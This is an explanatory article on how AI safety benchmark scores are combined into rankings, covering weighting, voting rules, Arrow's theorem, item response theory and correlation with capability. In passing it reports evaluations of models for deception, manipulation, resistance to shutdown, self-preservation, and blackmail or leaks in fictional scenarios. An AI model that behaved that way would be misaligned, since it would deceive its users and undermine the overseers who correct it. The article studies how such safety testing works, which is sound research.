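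The best way to check a ranking with missing scores is to calculate which values would change it. Qwen would fall behind Kimi K3 only if it scored below 54.1% on copyright. The other models all scored at least 56.9% in that category, so Qwen's sixth place is fairly secure. Qwen couldn't pass Inkling even with 100%. When a missing score could change the order, an evaluator can compare the models on only the tests they share, or leave the model with the missing score unranked. The Future of Life Institute left GLM-4.6 and Qwen3-Max unranked because they had no HELM Safety results.

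Missing results also change the weights when researchers pool results from several models. *Prompt2Skill* (2026) reports an average gain of 36.1% over its "Direct" baseline across 19 model-benchmark pairs. There would have been 20, but one model has no result for one of the four benchmarks. That benchmark therefore gets 4/19 of the weight, and the others get 5/19 each. This distorts the average only slightly. Low baselines, which the paper warns about, are a bigger problem here, as they were for average relative drops.

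### How item counts weight subjects

HELM Safety averages its five test scores. If it averaged over all its prompts instead, it would weight each test by its number of items. Kaiyom and colleagues list 58,492 items for BBQ, 38,961 for Anthropic Red Team, 450 for XSTest, 321 for HarmBench and 100 for SimpleSafetyTests, so BBQ would get 59.5% of the weight and HarmBench 0.3%.

| Model | Mean of five test scores | Mean weighted by item count |
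|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.982 | 0.978 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.970 | 0.986 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.914 | 0.975 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.906 | 0.949 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.866 | 0.964 |
| Grok-4 | 0.838 | 0.946 |

If each test were weighted by its number of questions, Claude would come first and DeepSeek would pass Llama, mostly because of their BBQ scores. BBQ's questions were generated from templates, which makes it easy to produce thousands of them. Its size was not chosen to reflect the importance of social bias.

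The same weighting happens inside each test, where it is harder to notice. About a quarter of the HarmBench items in the audit described earlier ask for copyrighted text. Suppose model A responds safely to 40% of those requests and 80% of the others, while model B responds safely to 80% of the copyright requests and 70% of the others. With a quarter of the items on copyright, B scores 72.5% overall and A scores 70%. If copyright made up less than a fifth of the test, A would score higher.

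Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, studied this problem on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks with 36 models. They grouped questions on which a model's predictions were similar, then calculated how evenly its performance was spread over the groups. For a group with a share *w* of the questions and accuracy *s*, the calculation first gives a mass proportional to

*w* × exp(−((*s* − *μ*)/*b*)²),

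where *μ* is the model's overall accuracy and *b* sets how quickly the mass shrinks as a group's accuracy moves away from the overall figure. Their measure, called Harmony, is the entropy of these masses, scaled to run from 0 to 1. It is high when many groups have similar masses and low when a few dominate.

They then removed questions that were too similar to others, cutting more from benchmarks with low Harmony. Accuracy changed little on benchmarks that were already even, such as BoolQ. It changed substantially on uneven ones such as PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions, and those changes were often statistically significant. This is good evidence that the mix of questions affects the average. It doesn't show that the trimmed benchmark is more accurate, because nobody showed that the new mix was closer to what users ask.

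Harmony can also be high when a model's scores are very uneven. If a benchmark has two groups of equal size and a model scores 100% on one and 0% on the other, both groups are equally far from the overall accuracy of 50%. Their masses are therefore equal, and Harmony is 1, its highest value, even though the average describes neither group. Uzunoğlu and colleagues recommend Harmony as a supplement to separate results for each subject, which are more useful for a safety decision.

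### Placings that survive every rule

GPT-5 ranks first in the HELM Safety table under the plain mean, the geometric mean, min–max scaling, z-scores and the worst-test score. It loses first place under weighting by item count, one of the two choices of references, or z-scores that leave out HarmBench. Claude's second place is no more stable across these methods.

Under every calculation above, GPT-5 and Claude score higher than Llama, DeepSeek and Grok, and Gemini scores higher than DeepSeek and Grok. Grok is always last, though in the average weighted by item count it trails Llama by only 0.3 points, which is within the rounding error.

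If one model scores at least as high as another on every test, no choice of weights can rank it lower. Five of the 15 pairs meet this condition on the published scores: GPT-5 over Llama, DeepSeek and Grok; Claude over DeepSeek; and Gemini over Grok. But GPT-5 ties with each of those three models on one test, and the unrounded scores might put it behind there. Claude over DeepSeek and Gemini over Grok are the only orders that neither the weights nor the rounding can reverse.

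Ranking the other ten pairs requires a judgement about which tests matter. Someone who cared only about XSTest could reasonably put Grok (0.97) ahead of Claude (0.96), but would then have to defend ignoring a 52-point gap on HarmBench. Stating the weights lets readers debate such choices. Mean win rates use only the order of the models on each test, so nobody has to decide how much a point is worth, but they still give each test a weight.

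## Combining rankings instead of scores

The usual ways to combine several tests' rankings come from the theory of voting, with tests as the voters and models as the candidates.

- A model's mean win rate is the share of comparisons with other models that it wins, averaged over the tests. A tie counts as half a win in the calculations below.
- The Borda count gives a model one point for every model it beats on a test, so with six models, first place is worth five points and last place none. Dividing a model's total by its number of comparisons gives its mean win rate, so both methods rank the models identically if every model has taken every test.
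- A Condorcet winner is a model that beats each of the others head to head, by scoring higher on more tests than its opponent does. Some sets of results have no Condorcet winner.

### Removing two models from HELM Safety

In the six-model table in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a mean win rate of 0.68 and Gemini 2.5 Pro has 0.60. Removing DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick from the comparison puts Gemini ahead, 0.60 to 0.57, although no model's scores change.

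| Opponent | Claude's wins out of 5 | Gemini's wins out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Each other | 3 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Grok-4 | 4 | 5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5 | 3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.5 | 3 |
| All opponents | 17 of 25 (0.68) | 15 of 25 (0.60) |
| Without DeepSeek and Llama | 8.5 of 15 (0.57) | 9 of 15 (0.60) |

Claude gets two more wins from DeepSeek than Gemini does, and half a win more from Llama. Removing only DeepSeek would leave Claude and Gemini tied at 0.60.

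Rounding in the published scores matters only where two models tie. In the full table, Claude leads Gemini no matter how Claude's ties are resolved. Among the four remaining models, Claude ties with GPT-5 on SimpleSafetyTests, and counting that tie as a full win for Claude would put it level with Gemini.

The next table shows how each test contributes to the result.

| Test | Claude's score minus Gemini's | Claude's wins minus Gemini's, six models | Claude's wins minus Gemini's, four models |
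|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | +27 points | +2 | +1 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | +3 points | +3.5 | +1.5 |
| BBQ | +3 points | +3 | +2 |
| Anthropic Red Team | −2 points | −2.5 | −2 |
| XSTest | −3 points | −4 | −3 |
| Total | +28 points | +2 | −0.5 |

When one model beats another on a test, the difference in their wins is one plus the number of models that score between them, counting a model tied with either as half. Mean win rate therefore has a unit that depends on the other models in the table. Claude's 27-point lead on HarmBench counts as two wins because only Llama scores between the two. Gemini's three-point lead on XSTest counts as four because GPT-5, Llama and Grok all scored between them, at 0.97. Like z-scores, mean win rates can give a lot of weight to saturated tests.

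Claude's HarmBench score could fall from 0.92 to 0.67 without lowering its mean win rate. But two more points on XSTest, or about nine prompts, would raise that rate from 0.68 to 0.80 and put Claude ahead of GPT-5, whose rate would fall from 0.80 to 0.76.

Head-to-head results are more stable here. GPT-5 is the Condorcet winner, and majority voting puts the six models in the same order as the plain mean: GPT-5, Claude, Gemini, Llama, DeepSeek, Grok. Removing any model leaves the others in the same order. The choice of tests still matters. Claude beats Gemini by three tests to two, so adding two more tests with the same results as XSTest would put Gemini ahead.

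Ignoring the size of each lead can also change which model comes first. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025) gives eight models' scores in four risk categories. GPT-5 has the higher mean score (0.93 to Claude's 0.90), but Claude has the higher mean win rate (0.95 to 0.91). GPT-5 leads Claude by 17 points on system and operational risks, which gives it one more win than Claude in that category. Claude leads by five points on content safety and two on societal risks, which gives it one more win than GPT-5 in each. The models tie in the fourth category. Someone deploying an agent with access to company systems would have good reason to prefer the mean score, or to look only at system and operational risks.

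### Arrow's theorem

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings can avoid every problem of this kind. With at least three models and two tests, no rule can satisfy all of these conditions:

1. The rule accepts every possible combination of rankings.
2. It always produces a complete and consistent ranking, so if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C.
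3. If every test ranks A above B, the overall ranking does too.
4. The overall order of A and B depends only on how each test orders those two. This is called independence of irrelevant alternatives.
5. No single test always determines the overall ranking.

Mean win rate and the Borda count violate the fourth condition. Majority voting satisfies it but can violate the second. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that compares three older models on accuracy, speed and brevity, using the formal logic questions in MMLU. GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and brevity. Each model therefore lost to another by two votes to one, so there was no winner.

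Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use only rankings, so it doesn't show that every leaderboard is arbitrary. A plain mean also uses the size of the differences between scores. Adding a third model can change which of two models has the higher mean z-score, but not which has the higher plain mean.

The theorem also doesn't show whether a problem occurs in any particular set of results. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, say that the theorem applies directly to leaderboards that combine rankings. Gordienko and colleagues object that its first condition is unreasonable for benchmarks, because real criteria don't produce every possible combination of rankings. Both positions are defensible, since a benchmark designer who chooses a rule before seeing results can't rule out a problem, but someone with a finished table can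 check whether it has a cycle.

Single-peaked rankings prevent cycles. Rankings are single-peaked if the models can be placed along a line so that each criterion ranks one model highest and ranks the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority voting then always gives a consistent ranking, provided the number of criteria is odd and there are no ties. For safety tests, the line might run from the most cautious model to the most permissive, with tests of harmful requests favouring the cautious end and tests of needless refusals favouring the permissive end.

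Gordienko and colleagues tested majority voting with 83 sets of models and 42 sets of criteria on each of MMLU's 57 subjects. It gave a consistent ranking in 93.7% of cases, compared with 66.6% for random rankings. With three measures of accuracy, the ranking was always consistent, as expected, since the measures differ mainly in how they treat formatting and extra text. With one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency, it was consistent in 80.8% of cases. Majority voting can therefore produce cycles when criteria conflict, but it usually doesn't.

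If there is no consistent ranking, Gordienko and colleagues recommend looking for a Condorcet winner. If there isn't one, they recommend shortlisting the smallest group of models that each beat every model outside the group. They tried this on 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection of machine-learning problems. Forty gave a consistent ranking, 21 others had a Condorcet winner, and 18 of the remaining 19 gave a shortlist that left out at least one model. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024) also argues against forcing conflicting criteria into one complete order. Leaving some pairs unranked is reasonable for a safety leaderboard, though less useful to a buyer who has to pick one model.

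### Diverse tests and unstable rankings

Zhang and Hardt studied how much a change that shouldn't matter can alter rankings. They first measured each benchmark's diversity, which is 0 if all its tests rank the models identically and close to 1 if the rankings look random. They then searched for the irrelevant change that would alter the overall ranking most.

For seven leaderboards that average scores, the researchers replaced some of a test's answer labels with random ones. By their calculation, this shrinks the differences between all models on that test by the same proportion, which amounts to giving the test less weight. For eleven leaderboards that use win rates, they ranked the top fifth of the models among themselves, then searched for a set of lower-ranked models whose addition would change that order most.

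| Correlation of diversity with | Seven score-based leaderboards | Eleven rank-based leaderboards |
|---|---|---|
| Share of model pairs that swapped order | 0.96 | 0.61 |
| Largest move by any one model | 0.77 | 0.50 |

On the Open LLM Leaderboard, which had a diversity of 0.82, reweighting the tests could swap 54% of the pairs. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests with a diversity of 0.13, it could swap only 12%. On more than half of the rank-based leaderboards, adding weaker models could move one of the top models by at least half the length of the list.

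Part of this relationship is arithmetic, because if every test ranks the models identically, no choice of weights can change the order. The results are also worst cases, since Zhang and Hardt allowed a test to lose nearly all its weight and chose the added models to disrupt the ranking. Their plots include artificial benchmarks at both extremes, which may affect the correlations. The problem isn't specific to the models they used, which are now mostly of historical interest. By the same formula, the six-model HELM Safety table has a diversity of about 0.6, though six models are too few for a close comparison with those leaderboards.

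### Eight voting rules on older leaderboards

*VOTE’N’RANK* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2023) applied eight voting rules to older leaderboards, including SuperGLUE and its predecessor GLUE. The systems are long out of date, but the results show how much the choice of rule can matter. On GLUE, the human baseline was far down the list by mean score, though it had the best scores on several tests. It rose 13 places to second under the plurality rule, which counts only first places. It also came second under the Dowdall rule, which gives one point for first place, half a point for second, a third for third and so on.

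With equal weights, SuperGLUE had no Condorcet winner, meaning a system that beats every other one head to head. Rofin and colleagues then checked whether other weights would let a system win or draw every comparison. Such weights existed for 10 of the 22 systems, including Google's T5, which needed two tests to have half the weight each and the rest to have none. Voting rules therefore don't remove the need to justify the weights.

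They also started with two random systems, added others one at a time, and counted how often a new system changed the existing order. The table shows averages over 50 runs.

| Rule | Changes on GLUE, 30 systems | Changes on SuperGLUE, 22 systems |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0 | 0 |
| Copeland (head-to-head wins minus losses) | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| Minimax (smallest worst defeat) | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Plurality | 5.3 | 2.0 |
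| Borda | 8.0 | 5.4 |
| Dowdall | 9.1 | 4.2 |

These changes may not always be mistakes. If twenty models score between A and B on one test and none do on another, A's lead on the first test may well be harder to achieve, and a Borda count gives it more weight. The extra weight makes sense if the twenty models are a varied sample, but much less sense if they are versions of the same model, which together provide little more information than one. Rofin and colleagues raise a related objection, that the independence condition doesn't account for near-perfect substitutes.

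### How many tests a developer would have to rig

Rank-based rules do have an advantage if developers train their models on the test questions. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many tests a developer would have to train a model on to lift it to first place. They assumed that training on a test raises the model's score on that test to 100% and leaves its other scores unchanged. They did this for every model on two leaderboards, MMLU (22 models and 57 subjects) and BIG-Bench Hard (4,507 models and 24 reasoning tasks).

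| Rule | Tests needed for the median model, MMLU | Tests needed for the median model, BIG-Bench Hard | Models that five tests or fewer could put first, MMLU | Models that five tests or fewer could put first, BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) | 14% | 0.98% |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) | 9% | 1.04% |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) | 5% | 0.33% |
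| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) | 5% | 0.49% |

A perfect score on a hard test can greatly raise a weak model's mean. Under mean win rate, the model gains at most one win per rival on each test, so it usually has to improve on many tests. Finding the smallest set of tests to improve on is NP-hard under mean win rate, so no known method solves every large case quickly. This difficulty offers little protection in practice, because standard optimisation software found exact answers for both leaderboards.

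The last two columns matter more than the medians because a developer is more likely to cheat with a model that is already close to first place. The 5% figures for MMLU represent only the first-place model out of 22. No other model could reach the top under pairwise majority or mean win rate by training on five subjects or fewer, while two others could under the mean score. On BIG-Bench Hard, slightly fewer models are within reach of first place under pairwise majority than under mean win rate, even though mean win rate is much harder to rig for the median model.

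The advantage can disappear when there are only five tests. Grok-4, which ranks last on HELM Safety, would need perfect scores on three tests to reach first place under any of the four rules.

Gordienko and colleagues also keep the set of models fixed, so they don't consider that someone could manipulate a mean win rate by adding models. Suppose Google submitted two extra models to the HELM Safety table that scored between Claude and Gemini on Anthropic Red Team and XSTest, and below both on the other three tests. Gemini would then have 25 wins to Claude's 23, without anyone training on a test question. A plain mean is easier to inflate than a mean win rate by training on the tests, but adding models doesn't change it.

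### When the set of models is fixed

Mean win rate's dependence on which models are included matters less when the set is fixed. A company choosing between six particular models doesn't need to worry that a seventh will reorder them. But someone still has to choose the set, and that choice can change the ranking. The six-model and four-model versions of the HELM Safety table order Claude and Gemini differently.

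Leaderboards also change quickly. When Kaiyom and colleagues launched HELM Safety in November 2024, it covered 24 models, none of them among the six compared here. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page lists 81 models from release 1.17.0. A change in a model's mean win rate between releases could therefore be due entirely to the addition of other models. Another leaderboard in the HELM family, HELM Capabilities, used mean scores instead of mean win rates in 2025. According to Gordienko and colleagues, its designers were concerned that mean win rates depend on which other models are included and are sensitive to small changes in scores.

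HELM's list of models may now change less. Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* says the software entered maintenance mode on June 1, 2026. A frozen list would stabilize mean win rates, but buyers would still need to compare newer models that aren't on it.

A head-to-head count is better than a mean win rate for choosing between two models because it doesn't depend on which other models are listed. Claude beats Gemini on three of HELM Safety's five tests, with or without DeepSeek and Llama. The evaluator should also report the scores, since Claude wins one of those three tests by 27 points and the other two by three points each. A head-to-head count also treats each test as a separate vote, which is hard to justify if some of them largely measure the same thing.

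## Whether different safety tests measure one thing

Averaging several tests is easy to justify if they all measure the same trait, because their errors partly cancel and moderate changes to the weights hardly affect the ranking. If the tests measure different traits, the choice of weights can determine which model ranks first.

Suppose model A refuses 95% of harmful requests but answers only 40% of harmless requests that sound dangerous. Model B refuses 80% of the harmful requests and answers 75% of the harmless ones. An evaluator averages several tests, and every harmful-request test gives these same refusal rates.

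| Tests in the average | Model A | Model B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of harmful requests, one of harmless requests | 76.7% | 78.3% | B |
| Three of harmful requests, one of harmless requests | 81.3% | 78.8% | A |

The extra test raises the weight on harmful requests from 67% to 75% without adding information about either model. Model A has the higher average whenever that weight is above 70%.

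### Item response theory

Item response theory uses answers to individual questions to estimate a latent trait, which is one that can't be observed directly. The two-parameter formula from the discussion of saturated tests combines a model's trait level, *θ*, with each prompt's difficulty and discrimination. Difficulty is the trait level at which a model has a 50% chance of answering safely, and discrimination is how sharply that chance rises around that level.

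If a prompt has difficulty 0 and discrimination 1.5, a model with a trait level of 1 answers it safely with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−1.5 × (1 − 0))), or 82%, and a model with a trait level of 0 does so 50% of the time. If the discrimination were only 0.3, the probabilities would be 57% and 50%, so the models' answers would be little evidence of which one is safer.

This method can rank models differently from a plain count of safe answers. If all the models answer the same prompts, the only feature of a model's answers that affects its estimate of *θ* is the total discrimination of the prompts it passed. Suppose a test has two prompts with a discrimination of 2 and three with a discrimination of 0.5. A model that passes only the three low-discrimination prompts has a total of 1.5, and one that passes only the two high-discrimination prompts has a total of 4. The second model gets the higher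 estimate despite giving fewer safe answers. Such reversals are probably uncommon, since Spagliardi and colleagues' estimates ranked models almost exactly as the models' safe rates did.

The formula also assumes that one trait accounts for everything the prompts have in common. Once we know a model's *θ*, its answer to one prompt should not help us predict its answer to another. Researchers can test this by adding a second or third trait and checking whether the formula fits the results better.

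### Eight safety tests and up to 192 models

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), which has two authors from AISI, ran eight safety tests on up to 192 models. The researchers fitted the two-parameter formula to each test separately. They then applied factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying scores that could produce the correlations between tests, to the 134 models with usable scores on every prompt.

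One factor explained 47% of the variation between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The table also shows how the researchers scored each test.

| Factor | Tests | Scoring method |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, Adversarial Humanities Benchmark, and OR-Bench-Hard in the opposite direction | Language models |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | Text-similarity model, classifier |
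| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Searches for set phrases |

OR-Bench-Hard consists of harmless requests that look harmful. Models that did well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench tended to do badly on it, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. Refusal strictness was almost unrelated to truthfulness (0.01) but correlated with contextual harm (0.65).

These correlations roughly indicate how often two measures would disagree about which model is safer. If two measures follow a joint normal distribution with correlation *ρ*, they rank a random pair of models in opposite orders with probability arccos(*ρ*)/π. This formula gives 15% of pairs for HarmBench and SORRY-Bench (*ρ* = 0.89), 27% for refusal strictness and contextual harm, and 50% for refusal strictness and truthfulness.

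It is more certain that one factor is not enough than how many are needed. Some statistical criteria supported three factors and others two, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues regard only "at least two" as robust. They also describe the factor names as summaries, not validated traits.

The groups' names may mislead, because the three groups match three styles of scoring. AdvBench consists of plain harmful requests, so "contextual harm" is an odd label for it, but it shares a phrase-matching judge with Health-ORSC. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) found that across tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted similar model rankings better than a shared subject did. But scoring can't easily explain the whole pattern. Language models scored OR-Bench-Hard as well as the other three tests in its group, yet models that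 did better on those three tended to do worse on OR-Bench-Hard, as they would if there were a real trade-off between strictness and helpfulness.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend averaging tests only when their scores tend to rise together. Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard scores raised the mean correlation among OR-Bench-Hard, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench from −0.18 to 0.78. But the reversed score gives a model credit for refusing harmless requests. With that score in the average, model A in the opening example beats model B whatever the weights, because it refuses more harmful and harmless requests. The average then measures strictness better but is less useful for finding the model most people would want.

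### Inside HarmBench

A single test can also combine several traits. Stewart and colleagues looked for one trait, a tendency to refuse harmful requests, in HELM Safety's results for 81 models. Of the four datasets that might measure it, three were saturated, with mean pass rates of 0.92 to 0.94. Only HarmBench, with a mean of 0.67, varied enough to analyse.

They hid a fifth of the pass-or-fail results, fitted statistical models to the rest, and compared how well each model predicted the hidden results. Their main measure, log-loss, is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability a prediction gave to the actual result. Lower is better. The last column converts each loss into a typical value of *p* (the geometric mean).

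| Statistical model of HarmBench results | Log-loss | Typical probability given to the actual result |
|---|---|---|
| Predict a 67% chance of passing every time | 0.63 | 53% |
| One trait, two-parameter formula | 0.470 | 62% |
| One trait, equal discrimination for all items | 0.330 | 72% |
| One trait, plus a minimum chance of passing each item | 0.322 | 72% |
| Three traits: standard, contextual and copyright requests | 0.258 | 77% |
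| Seven traits, one for each kind of harm | 0.255 | 77% |

The fall from 0.470 to 0.258 overstates the case against a single trait. The two-parameter formula includes the equal-discrimination version as a special case, so a successful fit must match the training data at least as well. The published fit statistics imply that it matched worse, which suggests the 0.470 comes from a poor fit. Stewart and colleagues use the stronger one-trait result, 0.322, for their main comparison. The three-trait model still does better in all five random splits of the data.

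Copyright requests account for much of the difference. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing protected text depends mostly on what a model memorised, which has little to do with recognising danger. The copyright trait correlated at only 0.45 with the standard one, which would put about 35% of model pairs in opposite orders. The standard trait and the contextual one, which covers harmful requests placed in a longer scenario, correlated at 0.79 (about 21% of pairs). Without the copyright items, separating standard from contextual requests lowered the log-loss only from 0.293 to 0.278. The improvement appeared in every split, but it raises the typical probability assigned to the actual outcome by only about one percentage point. A single refusal score for the non-copyright items is therefore a tolerable approximation for many purposes.

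The audit also compared OpenAI and Anthropic models with similar estimated overall refusal levels. Their pass rates differed on 13 of the 398 items, or 17 by a second method. When the researchers matched models separately on standard, contextual and copyright requests, only one or two items still differed. One explanation is that models with similar overall levels can be strong in different areas. But matching separately might also hide real differences between the companies, and the 21 OpenAI and 11 Anthropic models are far from independent. Stewart and colleagues therefore do not conclude that the developers are equally safe. Their results also depend on HELM's two language-model judges and a strict pass mark.

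### Bias tests that disagree

In *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?*, Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues (2025) ranked the same five models by three common methods. The first was accuracy on BBQ, the multiple-choice test of stereotypes in HELM Safety. In the second, a language model rated answers to loaded questions. The third measured how the emotional tone of a model's text changed when the researchers swapped one nationality or gender for another. All three covered the same list of nationalities.

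For nationality, Llama 3.1 8B ranked last on BBQ, second according to the language-model judge and third by emotional tone. For gender, Flan-T5-XL ranked first according to the judge and last by emotional tone.

One BBQ question shows how this can happen. A speaker says that a British friend was rude to all the guests at an event and an Iranian friend was not. The question asks who is a rude guest. Llama replied that the question was not answerable, and BBQ marked that wrong. Berrayana and colleagues argue that Llama's caution may be reasonable, since being rude at one event doesn't make someone a rude person. The other two methods tend to favour such caution.

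Five models are too few to estimate how often these methods disagree, and one of the five, Llama 3.1 70B, was also the judge. Results from so few models can mislead. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of −0.64 between two agent-safety scores across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but the correlation across 18 models was 0.02.

Desai and colleagues provide stronger evidence, from 53 models. Model rankings on the gender and race questions within one bias test were more similar than rankings on two different tests of gender bias. BBQ accuracy also correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, with an average absolute correlation 0.15 higher. BBQ makes up a fifth of HELM Safety's mean, so part of that "safety" score may reflect reasoning ability. Safety tests with the same label often correlated weakly with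 each other, though Desai and colleagues caution that this may reflect the breadth of a concept such as bias rather than bad test design.

### Evidence for a general factor

Some studies do find a single dimension. Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, including deception, manipulation and resistance to shutdown. One component explained 60.2% of the variation in scores, and the next explained 7.8%. Models that did well on one behaviour usually did well on the others, though resisting self-preservation was the main exception.

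This doesn't necessarily conflict with the AISI study, where needless refusals produced the clearest conflict between tests. None of Petrova and Burden's six categories covers needless refusals. One language model, Claude Opus 4.5, also judged every scenario, and a shared judge can make different behaviours look more alike. Petrova and Burden add that their sample had fewer models than behaviours, and that developers may train for all these behaviours together. If so, the average would predict behaviour well for current models but might stop doing so if training methods changed.

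A narrower test may be more likely to measure one thing. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) analysed refusals on MultiJail, a multilingual set of harmful requests, and found one dominant dimension across different kinds of harm.

### Safety scores and general capability

A shared factor might also simply be general ability. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues combined a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning into a capability score, then calculated its rank correlation with each safety test. They concluded that around half of the safety tests were strongly correlated with capability, so a developer could present a more capable model as a safer one. The table shows some of their results for chat models, with higher scores always meaning safer.

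| Safety test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| ETHICS (moral knowledge) | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.81 |
| BBQ questions with a clear answer | 0.77 |
| Resistance to human-written jailbreaks | −0.31 |
| BBQ questions with too little information | −0.37 |
| Avoiding sycophancy (repeating the user's opinion) | −0.67 |
| Lack of knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

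Newer evidence supports the claim for some tests but not as a general rule. Desai and colleagues found that tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with one another, but more capable models did worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. Petrova and Burden's general factor correlated at 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many ability tests, so capability accounts for about half of the factor's variation.

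The relationship also depends on which models researchers include. In Wang and colleagues' first group of 21 models, capability had a correlation of −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and 0.08 with resisting jailbreaks. After they added newer models, bringing the total to about 40, the correlations were −0.16 and 0.34. Both changes could be due to chance. Together, these studies suggest that scores on tests of moral or factual knowledge largely track capability, while scores on tests of how a model behaves often don't.

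Evaluators can adjust for capability much as effective robustness adjusts for a starting score. They predict each model's safety score from its capability, then rank models by how far they exceed the prediction. Wang and colleagues publish enough data to try this on R-Judge, in which models decide whether records of an agent's actions are safe or unsafe. Fitting a straight line to 18 models gives a predicted accuracy of 47.7% plus 0.44 points for each point on GPQA, a graduate-level science exam. (The accuracy here is the average of a model's accuracy on safe and unsafe records.)

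| Model | GPQA | R-Judge accuracy | Predicted accuracy | Difference | Rank before and after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.1% | 85% | 73.5% | +11.5 | 1st, 2nd |
| Nova-Lite | 42.0% | 79% | 66.0% | +13.0 | 2nd, 1st |
| o3-mini | 77.2% | 76% | 81.4% | −5.4 | Joint 6th, 13th |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 33.2% | 70% | 62.2% | +7.8 | 11th, joint 3rd |

The change at the top is too small to rely on, but o3-mini and Mixtral clearly swap places. Mixtral still makes more mistakes than o3-mini, so the swap doesn't make it the better choice for checking an agent's actions. The adjusted score is useful for other purposes, such as judging whether a developer's safety training achieved more than extra capability would have. The adjusted score also depends on how capability is measured, and GPQA doesn't test tool use.

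Adjustment makes more sense when a model looks safe because it is weak. AgentHarm tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks, and it counts a failed attempt as safe. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest AgentHarm safety score of the 18 models (0.89), but it correctly recognised only 4% of the safe records in R-Judge. Its high AgentHarm score may partly reflect incompetence, which a more capable successor would not share.

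### Composites as indices

A composite can be useful without measuring a single trait. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns. It adds ratings of five signs, including heart rate and breathing, that need not rise and fall together. On this view, a safety test's low correlation with the others can be a reason to include it, because it covers a risk they miss. Stewart and colleagues accept that a composite can rank models by overall safety well enough for some purposes.

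Such an index needs a defensible set of priorities. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) describes a medical leaderboard that ranks models by which of two answers people prefer. In an adjusted version, a clinician's finding that an answer is unsafe or inaccurate overrides the preference, which materially changes the order of the models. Readers can see this priority and disagree with it. The paper still warns against treating the result as a definitive safety ranking, partly because different models faced different tasks.

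HELM Safety's mean is harder to defend in this way. Three of its five tests consist entirely of harmful requests or attempts to provoke misbehaviour, and only part of a fourth, XSTest, measures needless refusals. With equal weights, a one-point gain on each of those three tests offsets a three-point loss on XSTest. Some buyers would accept that, but a company running a medical helpline might not. The weights also don't reflect an evaluator's stated priorities if a test measures the wrong thing. If BBQ accuracy mostly reflects reasoning, an evaluator who means to give stereotypes a fifth of the weight is giving most of that fifth to reasoning.

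People also use these scores for more than an index can support. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues note that safety results drive release decisions and marketing as well as leaderboards. A buyer whose priorities match the weights can reasonably use the total to make a shortlist. But a buyer who wants to know which model is less likely to help with a cyberattack needs the cyberattack results, because a lead on copyright or stereotypes could produce a higher total.

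The comparison with the Apgar score is also justified only if models with higher safety totals cause fewer or less serious incidents in use. Petrova and Burden list testing this as future work for their own benchmark, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues write that safety evaluation "has barely scratched the surface" of such validation. Until that evidence exists, evaluators can at least publish the weights at which a ranking changes. For models A and B in the opening example, they could report that A ranks higher only if harmful requests get more than 70% of the weight.

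## How often rankings change when evaluations are re-scored

Changing the scoring method can reverse a ranking, but such reversals may be rare in practice. To measure how often they happen, researchers need to score the same models in many ways and count the changes in order. In some studies, researchers re-score answers they have already collected, which isolates the effect of scoring. In others, they run the models again with different prompts or settings, which shows how much a ranking depends on the evaluator's choices, but changes the answers as well as the scores.

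### Specification curves

A specification curve shows the results of every defensible analysis of a data set instead of just one. The behavioural scientists Uri Simonsohn, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson described the method in 2020. A researcher lists the choices in an analysis, writes down the reasonable options for each, and runs every combination, called a specification. They then sort the results by size and plot them above a grid that marks which options produced each result. The grid in *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), for example, covers the three choices that most often overturn a published finding.

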